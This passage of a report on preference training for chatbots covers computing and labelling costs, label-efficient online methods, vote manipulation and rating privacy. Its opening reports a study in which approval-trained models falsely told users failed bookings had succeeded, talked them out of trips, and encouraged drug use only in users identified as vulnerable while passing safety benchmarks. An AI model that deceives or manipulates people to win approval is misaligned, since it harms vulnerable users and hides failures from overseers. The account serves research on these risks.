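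In one setting, users asked the chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking tool always failed. Users could not see the error and tended to give bad ratings when the model mentioned it. The model learned to tell them the booking had succeeded, or to talk them out of the trip. In another setting, users wanted encouragement for harmful behaviour such as drug use, and the model learned to give it.

The researchers then made only 2 percent of the users in the second setting likely to reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognize these users from their descriptions and encouraged them, while giving the others sound advice. To see why training favours this, suppose 98 percent of users approve of sound advice 60 percent of the time. The other 2 percent approve of sound advice 20 percent of the time and encouragement 80 percent of the time. Giving everyone sound advice earns an approval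 rate of 59.2 percent. Encouraging only the second group raises it to 60.4 percent, so a developer who looked only at the average would see a small improvement.

Ordinary safety measures worked poorly. Adding existing safety data, up to three quarters of the total, did little to reduce the harmful encouragement, though it improved scores on standard safety benchmarks. When only 2 percent of users were vulnerable, the trained model did no worse than the original on tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the false confirmations in the booking task, but the model learned to steer people away from booking instead, which is harder to detect.

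These results show that training can produce this behaviour under certain assumptions, but they don't measure how often it happens in real products. The simulated users followed instructions about what to reward, and the descriptions of the vulnerable ones often made their gullibility obvious. Williams and colleagues found that the model could still target these users without such direct hints. They also found harmful behaviour in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, which are small models from 2024. None of the companies' accounts describes a deployed model learning to target vulnerable people.

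Later evidence from real users supports one of the study's assumptions, that people sometimes approve of conversations that may harm them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (*Who's in Charge?*, 2026) used an automatic classifier to look for conversations with Anthropic's Claude that could distort users' beliefs, make moral judgements for them or lead them to act against their own values. The most common severe form of these problems occurred in fewer than one in a thousand of 1.5 million ordinary conversations.

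The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Those with a moderate or severe risk of any of these effects received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The comparison doesn't show that the risky parts caused the approval, because users rated whole conversations and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful answer to the same message. The classifier also made mistakes.

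Anthropic's own reward model showed less of a problem. Sharma and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 answers to each of 360 artificial prompts designed to invite problematic behaviour. They then selected the best answers using the reward model, which was trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Stronger selection barely changed the share of problematic answers. A broader reward may therefore avoid some of the bias in raw approval, but this one did not discourage the behaviour.

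### Approval against long-term benefit

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. A company can easily measure whether people come back, but that doesn't show whether they benefit. The rejected GPT-4o update had also scored well on whether people came back daily. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a month-long study by OpenAI and MIT in which 981 people used ChatGPT every day. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have used it more, but either way heavy use was a poor indicator of well-being.

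Meta's figures also suggest that short-term reactions predict little about later use. Giving hearts more weight raised the share of answers that received one by 0.028 percentage points. If the link between hearts and retention were entirely causal, that increase would raise the odds of a new user staying by about 0.02 percent. The link more likely exists because people who enjoy a chatbot both give hearts and return. Han and colleagues did not report whether the trained models kept more users.

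Training directly on long-term outcomes is difficult because each outcome depends on many answers and on outside events. Han and colleagues warn that retention is much harder to predict from individual answers than heart reactions are. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) proposes predicting several behaviours over different periods instead of a single reaction. A developer can then see which behaviour a model is exploiting and penalize it. For example, if hearts rose while conversations became shorter, needless goodbyes might be the reason. The method still depends on behaviour that a company can record.

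If the survey of randomly chosen users suggested earlier took place weeks after the conversation, it would catch some harm that immediate ratings miss. In the conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied, some people soon regretted sending personal messages written by Claude, and conversations with signs of such regret received fewer thumbs-up ratings than average. But people who had apparently adopted false beliefs gave more thumbs-up ratings than average, and most of them expressed no regret. They might give the same answer weeks later, so someone else would have to check whether their new beliefs were true to find this kind of harm.

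## What does each approach cost?

Training on fresh answers takes more computing than training on stored pairs. But a project that hires people to judge those answers will usually spend far more on paying them than on computing. Automatic judges and live users avoid most of that expense but have other drawbacks, some of which are hard to put a dollar figure on.

### Computing

A model can process a stored answer all at once, but it has to write a new one token by token. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) gives this as the reason DPO runs much like ordinary fine-tuning, while PPO and GRPO spend much of their time generating text. On a multi-turn agent task, *Agentic-DPO* (2026) reports that a step of its offline method took 1.6 times as long as a step of imitation training, and a step of GRPO took 13.6 times as long.

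The share of time spent generating answers depends largely on their length. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives figures for a 70-billion-parameter model generating 128 answers of 512 tokens each per step on 64 processors. Generation takes 30 to 45 seconds of a 50- to 75-second step, or about 60 percent, and scoring by a reward model takes about 10 percent. With answers of up to 16,000 tokens, *History Rhymes* (2025) measured a generation share of 84 percent for code and 91 percent for mathematics.

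Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, measured whole training stages for Olmo 3, a family of open models. Each model went through DPO on stored pairs and then online reinforcement learning with rewards that a program could check. The table gives the GPU-hours (one graphics processor running for one hour) for the final runs:

| Model | DPO | Online stage | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
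| 7B Instruct | 225 | 3,777 | 17 |
| 7B Think | 286 | 9,760 | 34 |
| 32B Instruct | 775 | 5,706 | 7 |
| 32B Think | 661 | 95,900 | 145 |

The Think models reason at length before answering, and their training answers averaged more than 10,000 tokens. The ratios do not isolate the extra computing needed for fresh data, because the two stages did different jobs. The DPO figures also leave out the computing used to make the stored data. The Olmo team used about 4.9 million GPU-hours, on a different type of processor, to generate data for several stages, including DPO. Making a fixed dataset therefore takes computing too, but it only has to be done once, however many models later train on the data.

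Online training is also harder to run. The processors that updated the Olmo models spent about 75 percent of their time waiting for answers, even though generation and training ran at the same time. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) reports 1,697 GPU-hours for its main online stage and 775 more for failed attempts, compared with 327 for all the offline stages combined. Training in rounds avoids much of the waiting because the model can write all the answers for a round before the updates begin.

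### A worked budget

Suppose a developer has a model with about 7 billion parameters and a set of 50,000 prompts, and samples four answers to each prompt in each of three rounds, for a total of 600,000 answers. *RLHFSpec* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a median answer length of 378 tokens for LMSYS-Chat-1M, with some answers much longer, so this estimate uses an average of 500 tokens.

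*To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) measured a top generation speed of 1,583 tokens per second on one Nvidia H100 processor in agent tasks. At that speed, generating the answers takes about 53 GPU-hours. If scoring takes a sixth as long as generation, as in the 70-billion-parameter example, scoring adds another 9. If each training round takes as many GPU-hours as the DPO stage of Olmo 3 7B Instruct, three rounds take 675 GPU-hours in total.

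EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that H100s rented for $2.74 an hour in mid-October 2026, while the median advertised price was $3.53. At the lower price, the 737 GPU-hours cost about $2,000, of which generation and scoring account for only $170.

Prices for human labels are harder to find. *Notes on RLHF*, by the blogger shubhamg, gives a range of $1 to $10 or more per prompt, taken from a textbook by the researcher Nathan Lambert. Digital Divide Data, which sells such labels, quotes well under a dollar to several dollars per comparison, and much more for experts. With one judgement per prompt in each round, the developer needs 150,000 labels, which cost $150,000 to $1.5 million at $1 to $10 each. In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert puts a typical contract at about $500,000 and says buyers throw away much of the first batches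 while they work out what they want.

The comparison below of the four arrangements assumes that the fixed dataset is public and used for a single DPO run, and that the live product is already generating answers for its users.

| | Computing | Labels | Delay between answer and label | Main engineering work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed dataset | $600 | Free | Months or years | Training only |
| Automatic judge | $2,000 | Included in computing | Seconds to minutes | Generating and scoring answers |
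| Hired raters | $2,000 | $150,000 to $1.5 million | About a week | Contracts, instructions and quality checks |
| Live users | $1,850 | Free, but scarce | Seconds to hours | Logging, safeguards and frequent releases |

Collecting free labels from users requires a widely used product. If users rated 1 to 3 percent of answers, it would take 5 to 15 million answers to collect 150,000 ratings. At the rate Meta's users gave hearts, 0.1 percent, it would take 150 million.

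The computing figures cover only runs that succeed the first time. In the Olmo 3 project, all the DPO experiments used 35 times as much computing as the final DPO runs. The same ratio would raise the $2,000 to about $70,000, which is still less than half the lowest estimate for hired raters. Salaries are extra, and for a small team they may well exceed the computing bill.

Longer answers would add more to the budget than higher GPU prices. An average of 10,000 tokens would raise the cost of generation from about $145 to $2,900. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that one-year H100 contracts rose by almost 40 percent between October 2025 and March 2026, from $1.70 to $2.35 an hour. Longer answers also increase the wait for each batch, and a larger model would be slower as well. *SortedRL* (2026) reports that one generation step takes 15 to 20 minutes for a 32-billion-parameter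 reasoning model. A judge that writes out its reasoning before each verdict would also cost more than the simple reward model assumed here.

### Getting more from each label

Human labels are the largest expense, so using more computation to choose which comparisons to request can lower the total cost. Google DeepMind's *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024) reported high performance with far fewer comparisons, but used them to train only the reward model, leaving the language model unchanged. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026), Asghari, Chute and colleagues updated both models after every 64 comparisons.

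Their method collects human preferences on pairs of answers for which the reward model's predictions are uncertain. The policy, a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, writes 16 answers to a prompt, which makes 120 possible pairs. The reward model contains 100 small networks that each predict which answer people would prefer, and the method picks the pair on which these predictions vary most. For a prompt about whether a comment was positive or negative, the method chose "positive" and "Neutral." because comparing "Positive." with "Positive sentiment." would have given the reward model almost no new information.

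One online method, which chooses which pairs of answers to label, needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match offline training with 200,000. The offline labels all compared answers from the original model. Online training with randomly chosen pairs also did much better than offline training, so choosing the pairs accounts for only part of the tenfold reduction in labels. Earlier work on exploration had reported reducing the number of labels by a factor of two to five.

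Asghari and colleagues also project that a million online labels would match a billion offline ones, a ratio of 1,000. The evidence for this is much weaker than for the tenfold figure, because the projection extends the offline curve 5,000-fold beyond the 200,000 labels tested and uses a fitted formula in which win rates keep rising towards 100 percent. The tenfold figure itself comes from simulated feedback. A reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro supplied all the labels and judged the final answers. Real raters disagree with one another, which could make the saving in labels smaller.

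The extra computing is cheap. The method generates 32 answers per label, including those it uses only to train the policy. Under the budget's assumptions, generating the answers for 20,000 labels would cost about $150 and save 180,000 labels, which would cost $180,000 at a dollar each. Delay is the greater obstacle. Collecting 20,000 labels in groups of 64 requires about 313 updates. If raters returned one group a day, training would take ten months, and raters would have to be on call throughout.

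A developer can also cut costs by choosing prompts before the model answers them. In *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues group similar prompts, try a few from each group, and check how strongly the model favours the answers that the judge rejects. They then sample more from groups where the model does badly, but still try the others occasionally. With Llama-3-8B, using 30 percent of the prompts in each round cut computing by about 70 percent and matched the results of using them all. Choosing 30 percent at random saved as much computing, but average scores were 3 to 5 points lower. A reward model supplied the labels in these tests. With hired raters, the same selection would also cut the number of labels by 70 percent.

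### Inspecting and repeating the training

Outsiders can check a developer's work when the dataset is published. Researchers could look for flattery in HH-RLHF because Anthropic had released it, and anyone can train a new model on the same pairs to test a different loss. But many fixed datasets stay private. Lambert notes that contracts often restrict buyers from releasing the data, and that outsiders usually don't see the instructions given to raters. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a model's behavior matches those instructions.

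A company that logs live feedback can use the log to repeat its own training run, as Tang and colleagues did with the saved pairs from their online experiment. It cannot use the log to fully test a different method, because the log contains no reactions to the answers that method would have produced. A full test requires a new trial with users, whose requests and tastes may have changed since then.

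Every new version also needs testing. In the experiments for *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026), evaluation took about 29 percent of the computing. Five-hour cycles like Cursor's, run back to back, would produce about 1,750 versions a year, too many for people to examine closely.

### False feedback

Anyone who can rate answers can try to steer the model. Suppose 52 percent of honest users prefer a candid answer to a flattering one, but 5 percent of all votes come from people who always vote for flattery. The candid answer's share falls to 49.4 percent (0.95 × 52), so users appear to prefer flattery. Collecting more votes does not help if the share of these votes stays the same.

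Weng, He and Zhou (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment*, prove a general result of this kind for both offline and online training. Their upper limit on a model's shortfall has one part that shrinks as labels accumulate and another that stays proportional to the share of corrupted labels. The online result assumes that attackers do not adapt to the data collected so far. Real attackers can watch a live model change and adjust their votes, so the risk may be greater than in theory.

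Scarce feedback is easier to manipulate. If a million answers bring about 1,000 hearts, 50 fake hearts make up nearly 5 percent of the total. A company can limit how much each account counts and look for groups of accounts that vote alike, but a fast training cycle leaves little time for such checks. People can also slip bad pairs into a public dataset, but developers can examine that data before training, and others can find the problem later.

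### Consent and private labels

Hired raters know that a company will use their judgements, and they can avoid revealing anything about themselves. Chatbot users write about their health, their families and their employers, usually to get help rather than to train a model. When a company lets users opt out of training, those who opt out may differ from those who don't. If people with medical questions opt out more often, for example, the opt-out will cause a prompt shift by leaving too few such questions in the training data.

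A fixed dataset also makes it simpler to remove the data of someone who withdraws consent. The developer can delete that person's records and retrain from the same starting model. When a model learns from users every day, each version builds on the earlier ones, so removing one person's influence could mean going back to an old version and repeating all the training since.

Randomized response, a survey technique from 1965, offers some protection for the ratings themselves. Before a rating leaves the user's device, a program sometimes flips it at random, so the company can never be sure what that person chose. A number called ε sets the level of privacy. The program sends the true rating with probability e^ε / (1 + e^ε), so a smaller ε means more flipping and more privacy. The company can still estimate the average preference, but with a larger error. Weng and colleagues show that the error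 grows by a factor of

c(ε) = (e^ε + 1) / (e^ε − 1)

The error shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so reaching the same accuracy takes c(ε)² times as many:

| ε | Chance of sending the true rating | Labels needed for the same accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95% | 1.2 times as many |
| 2 | 88% | 1.7 times |
| 1 | 73% | 4.7 times |
| 0.5 | 62% | 17 times |

The factor is the same for offline and online training. At ε = 1, it would raise the number of labels in the budget from 150,000 to about 700,000. A large chatbot company might collect that many from its users, but hired raters, at a dollar a label, would cost about $550,000 more.

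Privacy protection can also make false ratings more harmful. To undo the random flipping, the company has to magnify the small differences that remain in the data, and this also magnifies any false ratings that attackers send after the flipping step, for instance with an altered app. At ε = 1, a 5 percent share of such ratings does about as much harm as 11 percent would without the privacy protection. The harm does not grow if the false ratings go through the flipping step like everyone else's.

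Weng and colleagues' privacy guarantee covers only the choice between two answers. The company still sees the prompt and both answers in full. Someone who asks a chatbot about a diagnosis reveals much more in the question than in the rating, and flipping the rating does not hide the question.
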